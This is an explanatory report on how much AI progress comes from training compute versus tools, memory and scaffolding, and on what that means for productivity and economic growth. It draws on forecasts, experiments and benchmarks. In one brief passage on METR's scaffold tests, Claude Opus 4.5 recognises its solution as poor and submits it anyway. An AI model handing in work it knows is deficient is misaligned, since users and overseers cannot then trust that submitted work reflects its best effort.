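# The economic impact of scaling AI compute compared with adding memory, tools and longer tasks

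## What is being compared, and why might it matter for the economy?

Developers have improved AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude by using far more computing power and by adding software tools, stores of notes, and programs that keep a model working on one job for hours. Some forecasters expect these two approaches together to let AI do most office work, and national economies to grow far faster as a result. Whether the forecasters are right depends partly on how much each approach contributes and whether either helps much without the other.

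Suppose a finance director pastes last month's figures into a chatbot and asks for a draft report. The model takes in one block of text, produces another and stops. The director might instead want an AI to prepare the accounts themselves by collecting the month's bank entries, invoices and purchase orders, matching them with the ledger, booking missing costs and investigating discrepancies. Accountants call this the month-end close. The same model might do both jobs, but the close requires hundreds or thousands of steps, access to the company's systems, and some record of how the company treated the same items a month earlier. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, from May 2026, includes a "month-end closer" that runs the close checklist, prepares journal entries and produces reports. Staff approve the work before anyone acts on it.

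### Computing power in training and in use

A language model is a network of numerical weights, which are set during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes enormous amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training compute is the total computation used in both stages. The quantities are so large that researchers usually compare them in factors of ten.

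Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it runs. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of inference compute. A draft report needs a few thousand tokens. A close needs many more because the model runs again at every step. Developers have also trained "reasoning systems", which use more inference compute on the same question because they write out intermediate steps before answering.

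Better methods also matter, so effective compute is defined as training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a new technique reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, the same amount of training compute provides ten times as much effective compute as before.

### Tools, memory and long tasks

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request, such as a calculator, a web browser or a program that searches a ledger. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that passes the request to the tool, feeds back the result and starts the next step. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal in this way over many steps.

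The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The figures for a draft report fit easily, but a month of invoices plus the results of every tool call so far may not. Anthropic therefore offers "context editing", which clears old tool results as the window fills up. Starting a new session empties the window. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, write that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

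Lasting memory fills this gap. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple version, a directory that persists between sessions, where the model can create, read, change and delete files. An agent could note in March that a supplier bills quarterly and read the note in April. The model's weights don't change, so this falls short of continual learning, in which a system would get better at a job by doing it, as an employee does.

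Even simple notes seem to matter. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each run a simulated startup for a year. Once information dropped out of the context window, the models could keep it only in a scratchpad. Scratchpad use predicted success better than anything else they examined, but this is a correlation, and the models that take good notes may simply be better models.

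*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a long task as one whose outcome depends on keeping track of earlier results, respecting dependencies between steps, or recovering from errors, regardless of the number of steps. It describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the agent changed only two things in the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Another approach, the "time horizon", rates tasks by how long a human expert would need. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes an agent that must reconcile 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. For each line, the agent looks up the supplier's terms, computes an adjustment and updates the ledger. Each operation is easy, but a single slip can shift all the later ones onto the wrong record.

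### Aschenbrenner's argument

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known early case for very large effects. He divided progress into growth in training compute, growth in algorithmic efficiency, and what he called "unhobbling", which means removing the obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has.

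He put the first two at about half an order of magnitude a year each. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half of one is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The rates combine by multiplication:

- in one year, 10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times the effective compute;
- in four years, 10^4 = 10,000 times.

This total is the product of a hundredfold increase in computation and a hundredfold gain from better methods. Aschenbrenner's own headline figure was ten times higher, an increase of about 100,000 times between 2023 and the end of 2027. He expected two to three orders of magnitude from compute and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of two for algorithms. His overall best guess of five orders of magnitude therefore requires three from compute, which is the top of his range and faster than the trend he started from.

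Aschenbrenner used past models to estimate how effective compute translates into ability. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and he likened the change in ability to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He reasoned that a similar increase should bring a similar jump. This is the loosest step in the calculation, because a school-age analogy gives no unit for measuring the next jump. He acknowledged that progress could stall if developers ran out of text to train on.

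He gave no yearly rate for unhobbling, but he judged its effect to be roughly the same size as the other two. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of its people. GPT-4 also could not use a computer, and it could think coherently for only some hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens, so an agent would need to stay on course for about that many tokens to do an accountant's week of work on the close.

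Aschenbrenner thought that, with these obstacles gone, the chatbot would become a "drop-in remote worker". A company would onboard it like a new employee, and it would message colleagues, use the same software as they do and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He thought this plausible by 2027, which is still a year away. Firms must do a lot of tedious work to rebuild their workflows around weaker models before they get value from them, but they already know how to take on a remote worker. He therefore thought the economic value might arrive in something like a jump, before firms had finished integrating the earlier models.

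His most dramatic figure, economic growth of 30% a year or more, comes from a later stage of the argument, in which automated AI researchers build systems far beyond human ability, and those systems solve robotics and speed up science in general. He expected regulation and public resistance to slow this down in places.

### Why the ingredients are hard to separate

Developers use compute to add tools and memory, so the two don't have separate budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reasoning at length takes extra computation both in training, when models learn to do it, and in use. Agents also use compute whenever they work. Runs on Vending-Bench, a test built from long strings of simple business decisions, exceed 20 million tokens, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, that would be more than a year and a half of human thinking,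 which mostly shows that token counts are a loose measure of useful work.

Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. Aschenbrenner cites a 2021 experiment by Jones with the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computation during play made up for 10 times less in training. He reasoned that if language models behaved the same way, 10,000 times more inference compute might be worth about 1,000 times more pre-training. They may well not, because Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike a task such as preparing a set of accounts.

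The value of a scaffold also depends on the model inside it. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as its context window filled, so the engineers built resets into the scaffold. Fixes like this assume that a model cannot do certain things. Those assumptions become outdated as models improve, so a gain measured with one model may disappear with the next.

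Even a comparison that holds the pre-trained model fixed can fail to isolate the effect of better tools. Aschenbrenner reports results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on a set of agent tasks. The GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version that OpenAI released scored 20%, and a later version scored nearly 40%. More pre-training cannot explain the rise, but the last increase came from better post-training combined with better tools and scaffolding.

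Compute and agent capabilities, such as memory, tools and the ability to do longer tasks, make each other more valuable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if a single advanced chip could run a true human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the market rate when Patel wrote. On this view, progress on agents makes compute more valuable. Compute also affects how useful tools are. A model trained with ten times the compute still can't close a company's books without access to the ledger, but giving a weak model that access will only let it post wrong entries faster. How much of the gain is credited to each ingredient therefore depends on which one the developer adds last.

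### From capability to national output

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected within two months that Aschenbrenner's forecast was built on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. For an economic effect, four things have to hold:

1. More compute, tools and memory keep making AI systems more capable.
2. Capable agents can do whole jobs, including the parts that are hard to specify.
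3. Firms adopt them and reorganise work around them.
4. National output rises as a result.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are plentiful and easy to repeat on each new model. They provide evidence about the first premise but little about the other three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test scores and usefulness in practice.

The better evidence for the second premise comes from trials on complete professional tasks. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a 2025 test in which Penrose Labs, a research team in New York, had models close the books of a real software company month after month. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Errors then compounded, and balances ended up more than 15% off, or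 about half a million dollars. Those models are now old, but the pattern persisted in April 2026, when ERP News reported that accuracy was above 90% for classifying transactions and writing journal entries but much lower for closing the books.

As agents improve, the kinds of errors they make are changing. *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026), a test on financial spreadsheets, traced 85% of the leading agents' wrong attempts to misread instructions or poor professional judgment, and 13% to faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. Some agents used simple interest even though the instructions asked for the Canadian compound method. They already had the information they needed, so a longer memory would not have helped.

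Evidence on adoption comes from surveys, company records and the history of earlier technologies. In *What building an AI-native finance function taught me*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes the goal of a "zero-day close", in which the books stay reconciled all the time. Two years after she joined, OpenAI had the best available models but was "still building toward" that goal, and finance staff still signed off the numbers. Her admission is more telling because she has reason to advertise success. Electricity took decades to displace steam. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* dates the first commercial power station to 1882, but steam remained the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker is in effect a prediction that AI will skip most of this delay.

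Assessing the last premise requires national statistics and, for the future, economists' growth models. The assessment depends a good deal on which economic effect a forecaster means.

### Three levels of economic effect

The smallest is time saved on a task. Public Accountant cites a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used AI finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner and moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to client communication and quality checks. Firms that choose AI may differ from others in ways that also help them close their books sooner. The first figure measures calendar time, while the second measures a share of working time, and an hour saved adds to output only if someone uses it productively.

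Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A saving on one task raises it only in proportion to that task's share of all costs in the economy. If closing the books made up 0.2% of all costs (an invented figure) and AI cut that cost by 30%, the one-time rise in total factor productivity would be about 0.06%.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Economists usually break its growth down as

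growth of GDP = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour,

where α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. GDP can therefore rise because companies are building data centres, before any accountant works faster. In the long run AI could also act through the other two terms, if agents came to count as extra workers that firms can produce like machines.

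For a sense of scale, the steam engine added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth for 20 years in the mid-19th century, then 0.38 points a year for another 20, according to figures in Inference Magazine. That adds up to a productivity gain of about 12% over four decades. An economy growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 30% a year it would double in under three years, and one round of savings on office tasks, however large, could not sustain that rate.

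## How much productivity does more training compute buy?

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) measured how much training compute adds to people's productivity. In the experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks using models trained with very different amounts of compute, and all were paid on the same terms. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses for high-quality work. Less skilled translators saved four times as much time as more skilled ones.

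Translation suits a language model unusually well, because the whole job consists of turning one text into another. Most office work is more varied.

### An experiment with office professionals

Merali (2025) reused the title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* for a larger, preregistered experiment with over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Most came through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. They had to earn more than $40,000 a year, have at least a year's experience and pass a screening survey that eliminated about 90% of applicants. Nearly half had worked in their field for five years or more. Each person was randomly assigned either no AI or one of thirteen AI models, ranging from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

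The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a data analyst received test results for four versions of a grocery site's checkout page, calculated confidence intervals and wrote a memo on which version to adopt. In another, a manager had to choose between three steel suppliers for a $50 million transit project. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the work out of 7. A participant earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher, which gave participants a financial reason to work both quickly and well.

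Workers with any of the thirteen models earned $1.06 more per minute, including bonuses, than those without AI. The p-value, which is the probability of an effect at least this large arising by chance if AI made no difference, was below 0.001. Merali describes this as a 146% increase, calculated by dividing the $1.06 by an odd baseline of $0.73. That baseline is the constant term in a regression and represents one reference combination of profession and task. The plain averages are $1.34 per minute without AI and $2.30 with it, a rise of 71%. Excluding bonuses, the increase is 81% by Merali's method and 50% by the plain averages. The choice of baseline also affects Merali's estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in a decade, which uses the 81% figure.

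The average time per task fell by only about two and a half minutes, which could easily be chance. Average earnings per minute can rise by a much larger proportion if a few people finish very quickly, because someone who completes a $15 task in five minutes earns $3 a minute. AI may therefore have made a minority of workers much faster and the rest only slightly faster, if at all.

### Separating compute from better methods

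A model released one year later cut the time per task by about 8%, with a p-value of about 0.04, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Ten times the training compute cut it by about 6%, but with a p-value of about 0.31, which means an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about three times in ten even if compute had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the compute estimate runs from 16% less time to 6% more.

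This is weak evidence that compute has an effect, but it doesn't show that compute is useless. The estimate rests on 316 pieces of work by people using AI, or about 24 per model, and the workers and tasks differed far more than the models did. Before any adjustment for profession and task, compute accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in time taken. In separate estimates by profession, analysts and managers took about 9% less time for each tenfold increase in compute, while consultants took slightly longer with the bigger models. None of the three estimates is statistically significant. Nor is the estimate for earnings, which rose by $0.22 a minute for each tenfold increase in compute, about a fifth of the gain from having any AI at all.

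The experiment was probably designed mainly to measure how compute affects speed. In May 2025, Merali registered a trial on white-collar work with this effect as its main test. However, that plan was for 250 people, five professions and sixteen models, and the finished paper cites a different registration number, so the paper may report a different trial.

Merali uses the two estimates to divide a year's progress between compute and everything else:

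- Time falls by 0.0069 a month on a logarithmic scale, and 0.0069 × 12 = 0.083, or about 8.3% a year.
- Training compute in the sample grew about 6.1 times a year. The base-10 logarithm of 6.1 is 0.785, so a year brings a little over three-quarters of a factor of ten.
- Each factor of ten reduces time by 0.0608 on the same scale, so compute contributes 0.785 × 0.0608 = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.
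- The remaining 3.5 points are what Merali calls algorithmic progress.

Dividing 4.8 by 8.3 gives compute a 58% share of the gain. The paper's discussion uses that figure, but its abstract gives 56%, and the paper does not explain the difference. This difference is tiny compared with the statistical uncertainty. Dividing the ends of compute's confidence interval by 8.3 shows that its share could be anything from none of the gain to all of it.

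Subtracting one estimate from the other also has problems. The 8% figure includes workers who had no AI, counted as if they had used a model from November 2022. Part of the apparent yearly progress may therefore be the effect of getting any AI at all, which would make compute's share look too small. The 6% figure covers only people who used AI, but it is not adjusted for when their models were released. Newer models tended to have both more compute and better methods, so this estimate of compute's effect includes some of the effect of better methods, which would make compute's share look too large. The published results don't show which error is bigger. A regression on both compute and release date would help, and Merali describes one, but none of the paper's thirty tables contains it.

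Random assignment makes the people using different models comparable, but the models still differ in their training data, their post-training and how long they reason before answering. The "algorithmic" remainder includes the effects of all these differences, so it may contain gains from extra inference compute. A roughly even split fits Aschenbrenner's assumption that compute and algorithms improve at the same rate, but the experiment is too imprecise to confirm it.

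Taken at face value, the estimated productivity gain from more training compute is modest. Aschenbrenner's best guess for the end of 2027 involves about a thousand times more training compute than in 2023. By Merali's estimate, that would cut a 26-minute task to just under 22 minutes. This estimate applies to a person doing the task with a chatbot's help, so it can't be used to predict what a model could do if it took over the task.

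More recent experiments haven't narrowed the range much, because most compare a single AI tool with no AI, which can't show what a stronger model would add. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas's review of the evidence up to March 2026, reports that the assistant, based on GPT-4.1, raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and 0.83 among the more educated. Like the translation study, this suggests that weaker workers gain most.

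Repeating older trials has also become harder. METR found that experienced software developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. In August 2025 it began a new trial with more developers and newer tools, but it considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part when they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Developers who expect the most from AI are presumably the most likely to decline, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. A practical advantage of Merali's approach is that comparing strong models with weak ones doesn't require a group without AI.

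### Tasks that need other software

Merali also divided the tasks into two types. The analytical ones, such as the checkout memo, contained everything the worker needed. The others, which the paper calls "agentic", required several steps with outside documents or software. In one, a manager had to make a Gantt chart (a bar chart of a project's schedule) in a spreadsheet. In another, a worker had to correct a junior analyst's report on Greece by finding the right figures in two long International Monetary Fund publications.

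| Estimated effect | Analytical tasks | Tasks with outside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI, on total earnings per minute | +$1.58 (p < 0.001) | +$0.34 (p = 0.46) |
| Any AI, on grade out of 7 | +0.82 (p < 0.001) | +0.27 (p = 0.31) |
| Model one year newer, on time | −10.7% (p < 0.05) | −4.8% (not significant) |
| The same, adjusted for workers' backgrounds | −10.5% (p < 0.05) | −9.6% (not significant) |
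| Ten times the training compute, on time | −5.4% (not significant) | −6.5% (not significant) |

The $1.58 and $0.34 estimates compare having some AI with having none, and the difference between them is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The estimates for additional compute, in the last row, are nearly the same and both very uncertain, so they show no sign of a similar gap. The difference in yearly progress also mostly disappears after adjustment for workers' demographics, abilities and familiarity with AI. The results therefore don't support the idea that scaling works for analysis but fails for multi-step work.

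A more likely reason for the gap is that the participants used text-only chatbots with little or no access to tools. A chatbot could suggest the rows of a Gantt chart, but the manager still had to build it. For the report on Greece, someone had to find the relevant passages in the documents and put them into the chat. A better model would save little time on these steps, however much compute went into training it. Merali acknowledges that the models' agent abilities fell far short of what AI companies already offered, and that the design may understate what AI can do on such tasks. The $0.34 is an estimate of how much a chatbot helps when much of the work happens outside the chat.

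Evidence from actual use suggests a large difference between chatbots and agents. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues), which Perplexity helped write, compares near-identical opening requests to two of the company's products. Perplexity's agent worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for its search tool. Among software developers, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) associates autocomplete with 40% more code changes, and autocomplete plus agents with 180% more, although finished releases rose by only 30%. Newer tools also came with newer models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the tools.

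### Better models, but the same grades

For the analytical tasks, Merali also gave the instructions directly to eleven of the models and had the same kind of experts grade the answers. Those grades can be used to compare the quality of work by people alone, models alone and people using models.

People working without AI received an average grade of 3.52 out of 7. Models working alone scored 0.51 points higher for each tenfold increase in training compute (p < 0.01), and the best scored above 6. People using AI averaged about 4.35, and their grades hardly changed with the model they used: the estimated effect of ten times more compute was a fall of 0.03 points (p ≈ 0.85). People improved on the work of the weakest models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced alone.

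The 95% confidence interval for the flat line runs from a fall of about 0.33 points to a rise of 0.27 for each tenfold increase in training compute. That range includes a small improvement, but not one of half a point. Another table in the paper seems to contradict this finding, because it shows grades on analytical tasks rising by 0.38 points for each year of model progress. But that regression again counts people without AI as users of a model from November 2022, so the rise may only reflect the difference between having AI and not having it.

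Merali suggests that users settle for work that seems good enough. This would make sense when pay is fixed per task, but the average grade was below the 5 needed for the bonus, so many users would have stopped before their work was good enough to earn it. They may also have judged the answers poorly, or given the model only part of the instructions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

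People who consult a model can do much worse than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Given the full descriptions, three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that mostly relied on internet searches or what they already knew.

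The loss occurred in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because the user had left something out. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Even when the right condition came up, many users omitted it from their final answer. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones might ask better questions. Merali's participants also had an easier job, since they could copy the instructions into the chat instead of describing symptoms in their own words.

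Part of the problem may be skill. In a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject, Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that AI raised average performance, but very unevenly. The ability to get useful answers out of the model, filter them and check them predicted who benefited, while university grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts reduced the differences, so firms might be able to raise the ceiling with training or standard procedures.

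In a real workplace too, AI can speed up work without improving its quality. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An AI agent handled some routine chats while the workers supervised it and dealt with the rest. Service became faster, with no material change in quality. The experiment tested one system in August 2024, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would have raised quality.

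### When to hand over the whole task

If the best models do better alone than with a person, an employer might leave the work to them. On the analytical tasks, someone who pasted the instructions into one of the strongest models and submitted its answer unchanged could have expected a grade of around 6, compared with 4.35 for the typical AI user. They would also have finished in a few minutes instead of 26.

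Another tenfold increase in training compute saves perhaps 6% of a person's time on a task while they remain in charge of it, but nearly all of their time if it makes a model good enough to take over completely. Steady progress in models could therefore bring small productivity gains for years, followed by a large one when firms start to hand over a particular kind of work. Aschenbrenner expects a sudden jump in economic value, which depends on a similar change happening across many jobs at once.

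Other research supports the idea that the better partner should sometimes work alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

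One possible mechanism is double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who shares some of the AI's information but treats its advice as independent evidence. If a manager and an AI have both read the same optimistic sales report, the AI's agreement makes the manager more confident, although it adds nothing new. In the model, assistance makes decisions worse when the harm from this error exceeds the value of the new information the AI contributes. As the AI becomes more capable, letting it decide alone eventually works best.

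The opposite pattern appears where AI is still weak. *CentaurEval* (2025) used coding tasks built so that AI could almost never complete them alone. Experienced professionals passed 17% to 20% of them without AI and 30% to 33% with it. This shows that a model can be very useful to someone long before it can replace them. Because the tasks were built this way, however, the result is only weak evidence of how common such work is.

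The boundary has probably moved since Merali's experiment. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) tests models alone on professional tasks in fields such as law and consulting, and GPT-5 had the top score, 67.0%. On Mercor's current leaderboard for single-answer tasks of this kind, Gemini 4 Argon scores 83.6%. The test may have changed since 2025, but the models that workers can now use are clearly stronger than any in Merali's sample. If people still pull the quality of the results back to their own level, keeping them in charge of self-contained tasks now sacrifices more quality than it did in the experiment.

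However, many tasks aren't self-contained. Merali's graders assessed written memos, and no company faced the consequences of the recommendations. In a month-end close, errors compound, and much of the necessary information is in ledgers, emails and colleagues' heads. An employer would also need to know in advance which tasks the model does better, and that is difficult if staff can't reliably recognise the better answer.

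## What do tools and lasting memory add to the same model?

Researchers measure what tools and memory add by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold around it. Basic tools can make the difference between failure and success. Making the scaffold more elaborate than that sometimes raises scores a lot and sometimes has no effect, and it can multiply the running cost.

### Measuring tools in units of compute

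Five extra points on a maths test and five on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model as much as the tool or technique does. The calculation has four steps:

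1. Measure the performance of a plain model trained with compute C.
2. Add the tool and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a plain model would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a web browser does as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Developers trained Toolformer, a small model from 2023, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It did better than GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although its training took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. This gain is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, which would take about 2.6 years at Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute.

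| Addition | Largest gain | Weakest result | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | over 20 (facts, maths, dates) | no clear gain (translation) | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text from a database | about 43 (predicting Wikipedia text) | almost none (two other datasets) | under 3.3% | up to 10% more |
| LATS, an agent that tries and compares many solutions | about 400, but very uncertain (answering questions, compared with a simpler agent) | over 10 (short coding problems) | none | about 80 times more (coding) |

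These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and pieced the estimates together from other papers. Their figure of about 13 for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, compares models trained on more or fewer human demonstrations of browsing, so it measures the benefit of training on more demonstrations, which may differ a lot from the benefit of adding a browser. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models.

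In the LATS estimate for coding, extra compute in use replaces compute in training. GPT-3.5 running inside the agent did better than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute but 80 times the compute in use. This is a good trade for a hard problem that someone needs to solve once, but a poor one for a task that a company runs a million times a day.

A gain of 20 on arithmetic also doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute, because more training tends to help with almost everything. The gain can't be calculated when the plain model can't do the task at all. For example, no amount of training lets a model post an invoice to a ledger it can't reach, so C′ doesn't exist. The measure therefore can't be used for many of the tools that matter most in office work.

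The gains also cannot simply be multiplied. Toolformer's gain of 20 and LATS's gain of 10 on coding would combine to 200 only if the two additions corrected different mistakes. Eli and Joel tried to predict combined gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but they warned that the work involved a lot of guesswork and was only preparation for experiments.

More recently, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pre-training to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on tests of science and maths. That is a large gain by industry standards. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes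 2 times and occasionally 10 times. But the o1 estimate concerns a change in training and inference compute and doesn't include tools or memory. Newer tests of tools and memory mostly report scores and costs directly.

### Changing the scaffold around a fixed model

The clearest benefit is access to information the model lacks. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) asked models about events before and after their training data ended, and found that search tools were essential for the later ones. A single agent with tools was about as accurate on later events as on earlier ones.

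Adding more agents usually lowered accuracy. The researchers let the main agent delegate parts of the search to other agents, and tested this across 32 combinations of model, question set and period. Optional delegation was less accurate than a single agent in 22 of them and more accurate in 7. When the main agent had to delegate, accuracy was lower in 21 and higher in 10. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests more generally whether added components interfere with each other, using all 32 possible combinations of planning, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and self-review.

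How a scaffold organises the work can still matter a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested each of five models in three scaffolds, on 139 general-assistant tasks that involved browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The second had the model write a plan and then carry it out. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in all three roles.

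On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. This excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a better scaffold on these tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

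Some of the gap may come from the tools, since the simple loop used a web browser while the other scaffolds used a search tool. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. This may have inflated the gap too, because a separate planning step probably helps more when a model can't think at length before acting.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found much less. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and both companies have put a lot of work into tuning these coding agents' scaffolds for their own models. METR normally tests models in its own, more general scaffolds. It compared the two kinds of scaffold by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent completes it half the time.

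To estimate uncertainty, METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

Some of the failures suggest why. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 often finished by offering to do more, although no user was present. Claude Code and Codex are designed for users who check in now and then, but METR's tests are fully automatic.

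*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues, as many users of these products do, that much of the recent improvement in real-world work came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's measurements miss it. METR's comparison is good evidence against this view for work that an agent does alone. It offers little evidence about programmers who steer the agent as it works, and they may well gain from a scaffold built for that purpose.

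Starace and METR both compared scaffolds that already gave the model tools, so their results concern how well the scaffold organises the work. This seems to matter less consistently than access to tools. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which a stronger model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than the choice between variants of a scaffold.

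### The same result at very different costs

Scaffolds that produce the same result can differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds and five models on a single software job. The agent had to find a reported problem in an online code repository, create a separate version of the code, apply a supplied fix, save it, submit it for review and count the files in a folder. The researchers then inspected the repository rather than relying on the agent's own report.

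The smallest model had 27 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own hardware. It completed the job at least once under each of the seven scaffolds, but failed in two of the twelve combinations of scaffold and tool interface. Its successful runs used from 17,416 input tokens in Tau, a minimal scaffold, to 2,418,828 in Codex, 139 times as many.

The scaffold accounts for only part of that 139-fold difference. In the run with the higher token count, Codex also had a catalogue of 44 tools attached, while Tau used ordinary typed commands. With typed commands, Codex needed 83,247 tokens, just under five times as many as Tau. Among successful runs with typed commands, the scaffold with the highest token use needed about 18 times as many tokens as the one with the lowest. These figures come from single runs. When the researchers repeated the combinations that used locally run models, token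 use typically varied by a factor of 1.5 between identical runs, and once by more than 5. The large differences are probably real, but 139 is an extreme case.

One likely reason for the high token use is that a language model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold has to send the tool descriptions again at every step. One scaffold sent seven descriptions and looked up the others when the model requested them. Its successful runs with the catalogue used about a third as many tokens as those of scaffolds that sent all 44 each time. However, it was the only scaffold that worked this way, and it may have used fewer tokens for other reasons.

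At list prices, even the most expensive scaffold had a median cost of about $0.33 per completed job, which is small next to a worker's wages. Cost matters more for long tasks, and a good scaffold can reduce it. *Delegent* (2026) describes one in which an expensive model passes some of its work to a small one. On coding tasks that took the expensive model fewer than 25 calls when it worked alone, the scaffold cut spending on that model to about 60% of what it had been. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, spending on it fell to about a quarter.

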